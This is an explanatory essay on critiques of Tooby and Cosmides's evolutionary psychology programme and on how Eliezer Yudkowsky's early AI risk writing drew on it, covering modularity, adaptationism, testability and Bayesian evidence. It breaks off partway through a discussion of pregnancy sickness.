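# Critiques of evolutionary psychology and the AI risk arguments that drew on it

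## What did evolutionary psychology claim about the mind?

Evolutionary psychology is the attempt to explain how the human mind works by asking what it evolved to do. Used loosely, the term covers any study of human thought and behaviour that draws on evolutionary biology. More often it means one school, which grew up in the 1980s and 1990s around the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides of the University of California, Santa Barbara. "The Santa Barbara programme" here means their work and that of their allies, including David Buss and Donald Symons.

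The programme matters to the history of AI risk because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, took premises from it between 2001 and 2011. Biologists, philosophers and psychologists have criticised it heavily. How much their criticisms apply to the arguments about AI depends on which parts of the programme those arguments used.

### Selection, adaptation and by-product

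*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists three ingredients of natural selection: variation, inheritance and selection. Members of a species differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the differences that help their bearers to leave more offspring become common. Over thousands of generations, this process can build very complicated organs. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce, such as blood's ability to carry oxygen. A by-product, or "spandrel", is a trait that exists because it comes with an adaptation and not because selection favoured it. One example is the redness of blood, which *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2005) explains as a side effect of the iron in haemoglobin, the molecule that carries the oxygen.

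Both words describe a trait's history, not its present usefulness. Programming does not become an adaptation just because a programmer grows rich from it and raises a large family on the money.

These ideas imply what we can call the weak evolutionary claim, that the brain is a product of natural selection, which shaped human motives in some way. Animals that felt no hunger and took no interest in their young would have left few descendants. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, philosophers of biology broadly agree that the Santa Barbara programme is deeply flawed, but this does not mean they dismiss evolutionary theory as irrelevant to human psychology.

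### The five strong claims

Tooby and Cosmides set out their commitments as three premises in the introduction to their 1992 collection *The Adapted Mind*, five principles in their online primer, and six steps in their 2005 handbook chapter. *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015) restates the programme and opens almost word for word as the 2005 chapter does. The longer lists include the claim that the brain is a computer, which is common to most of cognitive science. The rest can be sorted into five claims that a critic could reject separately, each stronger than the weak evolutionary claim.

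The programme starts from the claim that **most mental structure is adaptation**, which goes further than the weak claim that selection influenced the mind. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection is the only known natural process that builds complex functional organisation, so a mental mechanism with many parts that work together must owe its design to selection. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) call the idea that every trait has a function obviously false, and their own examples of by-products include writing and surfing. To show that a trait is an adaptation, they say, a researcher must show that it has many features well suited to an ancestral problem, that chance is unlikely to have brought those features together, and that the trait does not make better sense as a by-product.

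They also claim that this machinery **fits an ancestral environment**, called the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, or EEA. An adaptation's EEA is the set of past selection pressures that shaped it, not a place or period such as the African savannah, so different adaptations have different EEAs. The daylight that shaped the vertebrate eye stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, whereas the conditions that led human fathers to provide for their children are, Tooby and Cosmides estimate, less than two million years old.

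For most of the social mind, though, the relevant conditions were those of hunter-gatherers living in nomadic bands of perhaps 20 to 100 people. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, note that our ancestors foraged through some two million years of the Pleistocene, and that the few thousand years since farming began are less than 1% of that. They think this is too short a time for selection to have built any complex new mechanism. Hence people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, although sockets are the greater danger in most American towns. This goes further than the weak claim that the mind has an evolutionary past, because it holds that the mind is designed for past conditions and can misfire wherever modern life differs from them.

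The most disputed claim is that **the mind consists of many specialised modules**, mental mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby compare modules to organs such as the heart and liver, which can't do each other's work. Similarly, circuits for choosing food might choose a mate badly. Many psychologists already accepted specialised circuits for seeing, hearing and perhaps language. The Santa Barbara programme extended this idea to reasoning, learning and decision-making, and its best-known candidate is a mechanism for detecting people who cheat in an exchange. Cosmides and Tooby also say that some circuits must integrate the output of the others. The modular claim goes beyond the weak one because it specifies what sort of parts the mind has. The weak claim would also hold if selection had produced one general learning mechanism and a handful of drives.

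Another claim is that **the complex parts are universal in the species**. Stomachs vary in size and in how much acid they secrete, but every normal human stomach sits between the same two organs and works in the same way. Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to be like this too, because a complex adaptation needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation. If only some people carried a complicated design, their children would tend not to inherit all the genes it needs. They conclude that people can differ in how much of a trait they have, but that one person does not have a complex mechanism whose genetic basis another person lacks. The programme's name for this is the psychic unity of humankind, or psychological unity.

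Buss and colleagues spell out the exceptions: some adaptations belong to one sex, and others persist in only part of a population because their advantage depends on how rare they are. Cosmides and her co-editors claim that the mechanisms are universal, not the behaviour they produce, so differences between cultures do not count against their claim. Unlike the weak claim, this one rules out people whose minds differ in basic design, apart from those exceptions.

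Finally, evolutionary psychologists claimed that **much of the mind's content is innate**. Cosmides and Tooby write that evolved problem-solvers come with "crib sheets", built-in assumptions about the things they deal with. They cite experiments in which babies less than ten minutes old turned towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions. In other experiments they cite, infants of two and a half months reacted with surprise when one solid object seemed to pass through another. Cosmides and Tooby were arguing against what they called the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the mind is a general-purpose learner whose content comes from culture.

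An "innate" trait in this sense can develop after birth, as teeth do, and can involve learning. The 2005 chapter gives the example of sibling recognition. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, a child learns who its siblings are from cues such as years of living together or the sight of its own mother caring for a newborn. In their data, the length of shared childhood predicted later sexual aversion even after they controlled for people's conscious beliefs about who was a sibling. The child has to learn who its relatives are, but the mechanism already specifies which cues count and what feelings follow from them. This view therefore goes beyond the weak claim by holding that selection supplied a good deal of specific knowledge and preference, and not only the capacity to acquire them.

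The five claims support one another in Tooby and Cosmides's texts, but some could be true and others false. For example, a mind might have plenty of innate knowledge but use a single general reasoner to draw on it. The mind's structure might also be exactly the same in every human being even if much of it were a by-product rather than an adaptation.

### Two other ways of studying human evolution

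Some scientists base their research on the weak claim without accepting all five strong ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Psychology* lists human behavioural ecology and gene-culture coevolution among the alternatives to the programme.

Human behavioural ecologists ask how what people do in a given environment affects their survival and reproduction. They often explain behaviour without proposing any psychological mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and they reject the idea that one period of our past produced all our important psychological adaptations. A case that Tooby and Cosmides discuss shows how the two approaches differ. The Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, share meat and honey across the whole band but share gathered plants only within the nuclear family. Finding meat and honey depends largely on luck, even for a skilled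 forager, so sharing works as insurance. Gathering plants depends mostly on effort. For an ecologist, it can be enough to show that sharing this way helps people survive and reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides also infer that people have at least two different psychological rules for sharing, each with its own sense of what is fair.

They object to explaining behaviour directly by its reproductive benefit because people do not pursue reproduction. In wealthy countries, people who could afford more children choose to have fewer. They call organisms "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", meaning that organisms run the programs that used to lead to offspring, whether or not those programs still do.

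Researchers who study gene-culture coevolution treat culture as a second system of inheritance, which changes under its own pressures and alters the pressures on genes. The usual example is dairy farming, which spread as a custom and then, in populations that kept herds, gave an advantage to people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. Tooby and Cosmides could accept that case, since they deny only that selection has had time to build *complex* new machinery. The two sides disagree more about how much of human thought comes from other people. Gene-culture researchers usually give a large role to learning from others, so their theories need fewer specialised modules and less innate content. Cosmides and her co-editors complained that evolutionary theories of culture often left out the mental mechanisms that absorb and transmit it.

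### Six arguments about AI, and a way to test them

Six ideas from the AI risk literature are connected to evolutionary psychology, some much more closely than others.

- The warning against anthropomorphism is that people should not expect an AI to have human motives or emotions merely because it is intelligent.
- The width of mind design space is the claim that human minds occupy only a small part of the set of all possible minds, so that an artificial mind could be very unlike any of them.
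- The fragility of value is the claim that a future which followed almost, but not quite, human values could lose nearly all its worth.
- The evolution analogy is the argument that trained AI systems may acquire goals other than the training goal, as humans did not acquire the goal of spreading their genes.
- The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal.
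- Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence.

An author may bring up evolution because the argument depends on it or only as a vivid illustration, and the two uses can look the same. The dependence test distinguishes them by whether the conclusion still follows when the contested premise is replaced with the weakest uncontested substitute.

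The following simplified argument is adapted from an example in Cosmides and Tooby's primer. The taste for sugar is an adaptation to an ancestral environment in which ripe fruit was scarce. Modern shops sell sugar cheaply. Therefore many people will eat more sugar than is good for them. A critic objects that nobody knows how scarce fruit was, or whether the taste is an adaptation at all. Even if the critic is right, the conclusion follows just as well when the first premise is replaced with the claim that people like sugar and do not stop liking it once they have eaten a healthy amount. A dietitian could confirm that claim without an opinion about the Pleistocene.

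But suppose the conclusion had been bolder, that people will overeat *every* nutrient that was scarce for their ancestors. A liking for sugar can't substitute for the history of scarcity here, because it gives us no information about salt or fat. The bolder conclusion depends on that history, so the critic's doubts about it count in full.

For the arguments about AI, the natural substitute for the contested premise is usually the weak evolutionary claim, though sometimes an observation about people or machines that doesn't involve evolution is enough. The hard part is choosing a substitute that is uncontested, rather than the old premise in milder words. An argument that still works after the substitution may be bad for reasons unrelated to evolution, and if an argument fails, its conclusion may still be true on other grounds.

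## How did its attack on social science reach AI risk writing?

The Santa Barbara programme is linked to AI mainly through *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), in which Tooby and Cosmides argued that the social sciences had made little progress because most social scientists shared a false picture of the mind. Ten years later Yudkowsky applied this diagnosis to AI research, which he thought had gone wrong in much the same way.

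### The model that Tooby and Cosmides attacked

This false picture was the Standard Social Science Model, or SSSM, whose reasoning they set out in ten steps. Babies everywhere start with the same potential, and a child raised in a foreign culture grows up as a member of it, but adults differ greatly between societies. A constant can't explain a variable, so human nature can't be what makes adults think and act as they do. Babies also lack almost every adult skill, so they must get those skills from outside, most obviously from the people around them. On this view culture shapes individuals, who have almost no effect on it. The anthropologist Robert Lowie wrote in 1917 that culture "can be explained only in terms of itself". Psychologists are left to study only learning, and the mechanisms of learning must be general enough to absorb any culture.

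Tooby and Cosmides agree that babies are alike everywhere, but say this is the only part of the model they can keep unchanged. They reject the inference that skills missing at birth can't be innate, because teeth are innate and also appear after birth. They also argue that universal mechanisms can explain differences in behaviour, much as identical pocket calculators give different answers to different sums.

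Their most ambitious objection is that the SSSM "requires an impossible psychology". They claim that a mind made only of general-purpose, content-free mechanisms could not do what human minds do, and could not have evolved. For example, the light that reaches the eye fits endless arrangements of objects, yet people usually see only one, because the visual system relies on assumptions such as that a sharp change in brightness marks an edge. Tooby and Cosmides make the same argument about language, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. They say a child could not work out the grammar of what it hears without some built-in expectations about what grammars are like.

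They extend the argument to social life with Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Other things being equal, selection favours a mechanism that makes an animal help a relative whenever

C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both measured in reproduction), and r is the probability that the two share a given gene through a common ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. So an act that costs the helper one expected child pays off only if it gives a sibling more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight. To act accordingly, an animal must somehow tell siblings from cousins and estimate what its help will cost and achieve. A learner that began with no preferences at all would have no reason to sort its companions in this way.

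This argument shows that a mind needs some built-in content, but not how much. A powerful general learner with a few assumptions about light, an appetite and a fondness for whoever raised it would not be content-free, so the objection would not apply to it. It would also have far less built-in content than the many specialised modules that Tooby and Cosmides argued for.

Tooby and Cosmides proposed replacing the Standard Social Science Model (SSSM) with the Integrated Causal Model. In this model, natural selection builds specialised mechanisms in the mind, which generate some of the content of culture. Other people's mechanisms then adopt or alter that content. Ideas therefore spread through a population somewhat as diseases do, influenced by the local ecology and economy, and evolved minds create culture together as well as absorbing it. In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences* (1998),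 they said that theories of this evolved architecture would revolutionise anthropology, economics and sociology.

### Did social scientists believe it?

Many critics have replied that hardly anyone held the view under attack. The philosopher Neil Levy wrote in 2004 that nobody had ever believed in a blank slate, not even B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who explained behaviour through reward and punishment. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson pointed to twentieth-century British education policy, which social scientists guided and which assumed that children have inborn talents.

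The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, one of the programme's targets, had made a similar complaint in 1984, when he said that no serious person held the blank-slate position. Tooby and Cosmides answered that Geertz had only swapped the slate for a general-purpose computer, which still gets all its programs from culture. They could quote him calling even our emotions "cultural products", and the sociologist Émile Durkheim describing human nature as "merely the indeterminate material that the social factor molds and transforms".

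Tooby and Cosmides had conceded Levy's point about Skinner twelve years before Levy made it. They wrote that Skinner and Chomsky both assume universal evolved mechanisms and disagree about how specialised these are. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) likewise describe the SSSM mind as "predominantly" general-purpose and "blank-slate-like", rather than completely blank. The charge of caricature therefore weakens the blank-slate slogan more than the position they spelled out.

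They refer readers to the psychologist Steven Pinker for further analysis. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Pinker named prominent adherents of the model, among them Skinner, the anthropologists Franz Boas and Margaret Mead, and John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism. Watson had boasted in 1925 that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor, a lawyer or a thief, whatever its talents or ancestry. Tooby and Cosmides quote the anthropologist Donald Brown's observation that this boast is compatible with even the most extreme modular view of the mind, because it concerns what makes people differ and not how their minds work. They complain that social scientists, Watson included, took it to mean that society makes people what they are.

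Crooked Timber's *Is this the same Steven Pinker?* (2009) accused Pinker of having caricatured the Standard Social Science Model (SSSM), and noted that his later explanation for the decline of violence seemed entirely consistent with it.

My reading of this dispute would be too kind to Tooby and Cosmides if it left out their own list of exceptions.

Tooby and Cosmides admit to "doing violence" to the differences among hundreds of intellectual systems. They leave out dissident groups in sociology, anthropology and economics, and they exempt researchers on perception, motivation and the psychology of language. So many exceptions make it hard to maintain that the Standard Social Science Model was the consensus of the social sciences for a century. Their quotations do show that some very influential anthropologists and sociologists gave human nature almost no role in their explanations.

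The philosopher Robert Richardson raised a more serious objection in 2007, that Tooby and Cosmides offer a false choice between an untenable view and their own. Refuting Durkheim doesn't refute the many positions in between, including the view that the mind is a powerful general learner with a few inherited drives.

### What Yudkowsky took from it

Yudkowsky's first long work on AI safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), already drew on an evolutionary view of human nature. It begins by tracing the stories people tell about AI, with their enslavements, revolts and betrayals, to evolved human social instincts. One section is titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and another concerns how biased beliefs evolve in social animals that deceive each other imperfectly. It is hard to say how much of this comes from Tooby and Cosmides in particular, because evolutionary accounts of selfishness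 and self-deception were widespread by then. The biologist Robert Trivers, for example, had linked deception to self-deception in the 1970s.

A year later, the debt is explicit in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in a book in 2007), whose abstract places the study of general intelligence within the Integrated Causal Model. Yudkowsky repeats the argument that complex adaptations must be universal in a species, and illustrates it with numbers. If an eye needed five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each were present in 20% of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye, so selection could hardly build anything further on it.

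He also blames the SSSM for a "blank-slate" habit of thought in AI. The worst symptom, in his opinion, was "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence, as a few equations explain electromagnetism. He quotes Tooby and Cosmides contrasting biology with physics. They say that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build simple and general designs, so psychologists should expect a collection of very different mechanisms.

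Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had wasted decades by treating one feature of the mind after another, such as logic or parallel processing, as the key to the rest. He complained that they had barely reused the ideas in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, and had treated it as a failed theory rather than a useful tool.

Yudkowsky also drew a practical lesson from his adaptationism, that an engineer who wants to simplify the human design should worry about leaving out something important. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had warned that many traits are by-products. Yudkowsky granted that a trait need not be an adaptation, but added that "in practice the adaptationists usually win". His example was face recognition, which looks like a narrow human speciality of no use to an early AI. Evidence from brain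 damage suggested that the same circuits also help people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a builder who dropped them might lose much more than face recognition.

Yudkowsky did not accept all of Tooby and Cosmides's programme. They mostly looked for mechanisms that solve ancestral problems, while he looked for parts with internal functions. He wrote that the heart is an organ for supplying oxygen to the body, not for running down prey.

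He returned to the disagreement five years later, when a reader asked whether Tooby and Cosmides were right that specialised modules dominate human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2007), in a comment under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, answered that they were "certainly righter" than the SSSM but had "swung the pendulum slightly too far". He argued that humans can learn far more tasks their ancestors never faced than chimpanzees can, and that no number of task-specific modules could explain this. He thought the important divisions were between components such as memory and category formation, and described his 2002 paper as a partial reply to Tooby and Cosmides on this point. He also said there that they had been on the wrong side of an argument with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky over how far human biases are useful adaptations and how far they reflect limits on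 computation.

### The forecast about how to build AI

Yudkowsky thus took from the programme the view that people share a complicated evolved psychology that an AI need not have. He also drew on it to forecast that general intelligence would require many interdependent subsystems, which its designers would have to get right, and would not come from one generic learning method.

The view of human nature does not imply the forecast. If evolution has no tendency to build simply, the human mind may well be complicated, but a much simpler mind might still do the same work. To reach the forecast, Yudkowsky needed to assume that most of the complexity is there because intelligence requires it. His confidence in the adaptationists supported this assumption, as did the failure of the previous fifty years' simple methods to produce general intelligence.

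Tooby and Cosmides had used the failures of AI in a similar way. They wrote in 1992 that nobody could take seriously the idea that human language ability is simple, given how much engineering and genius had gone into machines that still came nowhere near it.

Later AI systems have weakened both arguments from failure. Most of the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 use a transformer, a neural network made of many layers with much the same structure. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train it further on human feedback and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The networks converse fluently, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although nobody writes a grammar module or a programming module for them. Yudkowsky had listed neural networks among the tools that were "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent,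 and warned that "genericity is not the same as generality". But a generic method took AI much further towards generality than the designed subsystems he recommended.

Yudkowsky has a reasonable defence. He wrote that such methods could be trained on any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power, and computing power then grew enormously. He also claimed that intelligence is a complicated system of specialised parts, which could be true of a trained network even though nobody designed the parts. In 2022, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in a text and continue it. People wrote the training text, so some of the complexity Yudkowsky thought designers would have to supply may have come from the data.

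These points support much of what he said about intelligence, but not his advice about how to build it. If training can produce the specialised parts by itself, then relying on one learning method and waiting for more computing power was a better strategy in 2002 than he allowed.

The result is less informative about people. A language model trains on thousands of times more words than a child hears, so its success doesn't show that children learn language the same way. But it does weaken the argument that children must have specialised machinery for language because a general learner could not acquire it at all.

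### Influence and dependence

Jacob Cannell argued in a 2015 essay that the brain is a universal learning machine. In a later exchange on the forum LessWrong, he called the Sequences, essays that Yudkowsky wrote mainly between 2007 and 2009, "tragically flawed". He admired the writing, but said that the essays relied on a view of the brain as a jumble of evolved, specialised programs, and that the success of deep learning had since discredited this view.

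Another user asked which passage of the Sequences depended on it, because as far as he could tell none did. Cannell pointed to the 2007 comment, the 2002 paper and *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a Yudkowsky essay that opens with a quotation from Tooby and Cosmides. He also cited Yudkowsky's essays on the fragility of value and on mind design space, which he considered central to the case for AI risk. The other user objected that Cannell had shown what Yudkowsky read and roughly agreed with, but had not identified a false statement in any of the essays. Cannell replied that he was tracing the influence of a general outlook, not criticising "some super specific thing".

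Cannell has strong evidence for the influence, most of it from Yudkowsky's own words. But Cannell's opponent was asking whether the argument depends on that influence, and a quotation at the start of an essay can't establish that. We would have to examine the argument itself to see whether the conclusion in the essay's title requires a mind full of modules or only a few inherited drives.

Still, a mistaken outlook can do harm without appearing as a premise. Someone who expects programmers to design an AI part by part will naturally ask which goals they should write into it, and may think less about the goals a network could pick up in training. That mistake would lie in the choice of questions, so no single passage would contain it. But to show that a particular conclusion about AI risk was wrong, Cannell still had to identify the sentence where his opponent's argument failed.

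## Are evolutionary explanations of the mind just-so stories?

In *Just So Stories* (1902), Rudyard Kipling told children how the leopard got its spots and the camel got its hump. Critics of evolutionary psychology use the name for explanations that fit the facts only because someone made them up to fit. The accusation combines three complaints: that nobody can test the hypotheses, that researchers test them only against weak rivals, and that a correct prediction about how people behave today doesn't show how the behaviour evolved. A good reply to one complaint may not answer the others.

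### How one story replaces another

The classic source of the just-so story objection is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). It predates the Santa Barbara programme and is mostly about shells, skulls and birds. In architecture, a spandrel is the tapering triangular space between two rounded arches that meet at a right angle. Resting a dome on rounded arches creates spandrels whether or not the architect wants them. Artists fitted mosaics to the four spandrels under the great dome of St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics.

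Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists routinely made the visitor's mistake. A biologist divides an organism into traits and explains each one as the best possible design for some job. Even the division can mislead. The human chin looks like a trait with its own purpose, but Gould and Lewontin describe it as the product of two interacting areas of growth in the jaw. If a trait turns out to be badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise that allows a better design elsewhere, so flaws are also credited to selection. If one explanation fails, the biologist looks for another of the same type. Horns and antlers, for example, were first explained as weapons against predators and later as symbols of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin accept that the newer explanations may all be right, but they object that a failure so rarely leads anyone to ask whether the trait is "for"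 anything.

Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed dummy of a male near the nests of two pairs while the males were out looking for food, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their own mates. By the third, they attacked the dummy much less and their mates hardly at all. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while they can still lose paternity. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the birds had simply recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

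When another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team proposed that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so males could not risk being so possessive. They added that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory was if careful study could never count against it.

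They also listed ways a trait can arise without being selected, or fail to arise even though it would have been useful. Most new mutations, including beneficial ones, disappear by chance. If a mutation gives its carriers a small proportional advantage *s* in reproduction, its probability of spreading through the population is only about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage is therefore lost about 98 times out of 100. This seriously weakens the argument that a mental mechanism must have evolved because our ancestors would have benefited from it.

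### Three kinds of adaptationism

Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, later said that the paper had attacked "panadaptationism", the view that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, and not natural selection itself. Few people would own up to panadaptationism, so it helps to have a finer classification. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views that are logically independent of one another:

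- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that we can predict and explain most of what evolves by looking at selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important problem in biology, and that selection solves it.
- Methodological adaptationism holds that biologists do best to begin by looking for good design, whatever they end up finding.

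On Godfrey-Smith's reading, Gould and Lewontin attack the empirical and methodological versions of adaptationism. The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the method by its results, saying that asking what an organ is for had been behind every advance in physiology for centuries. "Every" is too strong, but the argument is reasonable in form and doesn't require most traits to be adaptations.

Tooby and Cosmides are harder to classify. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that evolutionary psychologists are closest to explanatory adaptationism. This fits Cosmides and Tooby's claim about complex functional organisation. In 1995 they combined that claim with the concession that most of an organism is incidental to its functions, so a list of by-products, however long, can't refute the claim. But the view gives little guidance about particular cases, because it explains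 where complex design comes from without establishing whether jealousy or a sense of fairness is an example of it.

The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd objects to evolutionary psychologists' methods more than to their stated views. In *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, Lloyd (1999) accuses Cosmides and Tooby of a "ritual recitation" of the alternatives to adaptation, after which they give weight only to adaptation. Pointing out that they acknowledge the alternatives therefore doesn't answer her criticism.

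The philosopher David Buller, another leading critic, is an adaptationist himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks evolutionary psychologists look for too narrow a range of adaptations. They expect universal, organ-like mechanisms, but selection can also favour flexible responses to circumstances, or keep acting on traits that still vary from person to person.

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick disputes that the three views can be held separately in practice. She argues that the usual defences of the empirical and methodological versions tacitly assume the explanatory one. Without the assumption that adaptation is the central question of evolutionary biology, she says, the remaining claims are modest enough for adaptationism's traditional opponents to accept. If she is right, counting how many traits are adaptations will not end the dispute, because the two sides also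 disagree about which questions matter most.

### Can the hypotheses fail?

The charge that individual hypotheses are untestable is mostly false, because a prediction that failed a test must have been testable. The bluebird hypothesis led the second team to expect jealous males in a closely related species, and they didn't find any. Lloyd herself argues that experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug in 1992 contradicted one of Cosmides's predictions about reasoning.

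The general commitment behind the hypotheses is much harder to test, because a researcher can always abandon one adaptive explanation and look for another. Ketelaar and Ellis (2000), in *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?*, defend this practice by drawing on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists normally protect the core of a research programme and revise the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. He judged a programme by whether its revisions led to new predictions that came true.

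Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and discovered Neptune. They tried the same move with Mercury, but the planet they looked for didn't exist. They couldn't have told the good revision from the bad one by logic alone and had to check with a telescope.

By this standard, it was legitimate to suggest that eastern bluebirds have few spare females, as long as someone then counted them. Ketelaar and Ellis argue that evolutionary psychology as a whole meets the standard, because it has absorbed apparent anomalies and gone on to produce new findings. I think this is the right way to judge a research programme.

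This defence answers the charge of untestability, but it is only as strong as the findings behind it, so it is weaker whenever a well-known result fails to replicate.

### Tests against weak rivals

A successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if its rivals gave us less reason to expect the same result. Bayes's rule makes this exact. For an adaptation hypothesis A, a by-product or learning hypothesis B, and a new piece of evidence E,

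P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The odds favoring one explanation over another after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. If the bluebirds were 90% likely to calm down under both the jealousy explanation and the explanation that they recognized the dummy, the multiplier is 1, and Barash's observations gave him no reason to prefer jealousy.

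Buller makes this kind of objection to research on mate choice. Evolutionary psychologists explain women's preference for high-status men as an adaptation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Buller replies that some of their data fit at least as well with the hypothesis that people pair up with partners of similar status. Both hypotheses predict that well-off women will prefer well-off men, so researchers have to ask poorer women too if they want to tell the hypotheses apart.

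Buller (2005), in *Evolutionary psychology: the emperor's new paradigm*, calls the evidence for several of the programme's best-known discoveries "inconclusive, at best", including the cheater-detection module, a sex difference in jealousy, and an account of parental love meant to explain why stepchildren suffer more abuse. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* points to more than twenty years of evidence on stepchildren from Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, and to their detailed replies to Buller. Better data could settle this part of the dispute.

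Lloyd's example is more troubling, because Cosmides used her theory to help rule out a rival. She used a reasoning test to argue that people have evolved procedures for handling social exchange. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people instead learn general rules about permission and obligation from experience. Lloyd argues that the experiments did not decide between the two theories. Cosmides favoured her own by arguing that natural selection would have produced specialised mechanisms, which was part of what she needed to show.

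Cosmides and Tooby also argued that people's intuitions about exchange appear without "explicit instruction", and took this as evidence that they are not learned. Lloyd answers that other primates develop complicated social skills with very little explicit instruction. Children also learn a great deal that nobody deliberately teaches them.

Evolutionary psychologists often reply that they made their predictions before they had the data. Cosmides and Tooby say their theory pointed them to design features "that no one was looking for". This is a good answer to the suspicion that they invented the story afterwards, and rival theories often don't make the same surprising predictions. But predicting a result in advance doesn't rule out a rival theory that nobody has worked out yet. Gigerenzer and Hug credited Cosmides with introducing the idea of cheater detection, but noted that someone could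 have derived it from research on how children come to understand deception.

### From present behaviour to past selection

A hypothesis may describe how people behave now better than any rival and still be wrong about the past. Devendra Singh, for example, showed men drawings of women and found that they preferred a waist about 0.7 times as wide as the hips. He explained the preference as an adaptation for choosing fertile mates. Other researchers have reported conflicting results from other populations, but even if men everywhere shared the preference, that would not show that selection favoured it, or favoured it because it helped men choose fertile mates. Men everywhere might learn the same preference from similar experiences.

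Lloyd points out that the experiments on social exchange did not test whether the pattern of reasoning was a well-defined biological trait, whether differences in it correlated with differences in reproductive success, or whether something other than adaptation explained it better. She also notes that Cosmides defines exchange by *perceived* costs and benefits. Selection acts on actual effects on reproduction, so the evolutionary explanation needs evidence that what our ancestors perceived as a cost generally reduced their reproductive success.

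These standards are hard to meet when a species' ancestors are dead. Biologists accept that the eye is an adaptation without having measured the reproductive success of the animals in which it first evolved. They accept it because the eye's parts fit together, and fit the behaviour of light, far too well for chance or a side effect to be a serious explanation. Evolutionary psychologists appeal to the same kind of evidence when they apply Cosmides and Tooby's test for an adaptation.

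Only this one of the three replies directly addresses the missing history. Its strength depends on how many separate details make sense if the trait had the proposed function and are hard to explain otherwise. The eye has dozens of such details, while a preference for one ratio in a set of drawings has very few, and surveying another country doesn't add to them. The argument also assumes that we can identify the ancestral problem and match a present mechanism to it, which the philosopher Subrena Smith doubts.

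### Pregnancy sickness

Pregnancy sickness is a good test because explaining it as an adaptation and explaining it as a by-product are equally plausible. About two-thirds of women feel sick or vomit in early pregnancy. Margie Profet, in a chapter of *The Adapted Mind* (1992), argued that this protects the embryo by making the mother avoid toxins, especially those in bitter plants. On the by-product account, hormones from a healthy pregnancy happen to cause nausea. In *Morning Sickness* (2000), the biologists Samuel Flaxman and Paul Sherman reviewed the evidence and favored adaptation.

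They pointed out that the symptoms are at their worst when the embryo's organs are forming and chemicals can do the most damage. But we should expect roughly this timing whether the nausea evolved to protect the embryo or is just a side effect of hormones, because chorionic gonadotropin, a placental hormone that researchers have long suspected of causing the nausea, also peaks towards the end of the first trimester.

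Women who feel sick during pregnancy are also less likely to miscarry. Stefanie Hinkle and colleagues confirmed this in 2016 in a study of 797 pregnancies among women who had lost one or two before. Compared with women who had neither symptom, those with nausea alone had about half the risk of loss, and those with both nausea and vomiting had about a quarter. The sickness may protect the embryo, but a thriving placenta also produces more hormone than a failing one, so a healthy pregnancy could instead cause the nausea. The correlation is strong, but it does little to separate the two explanations.

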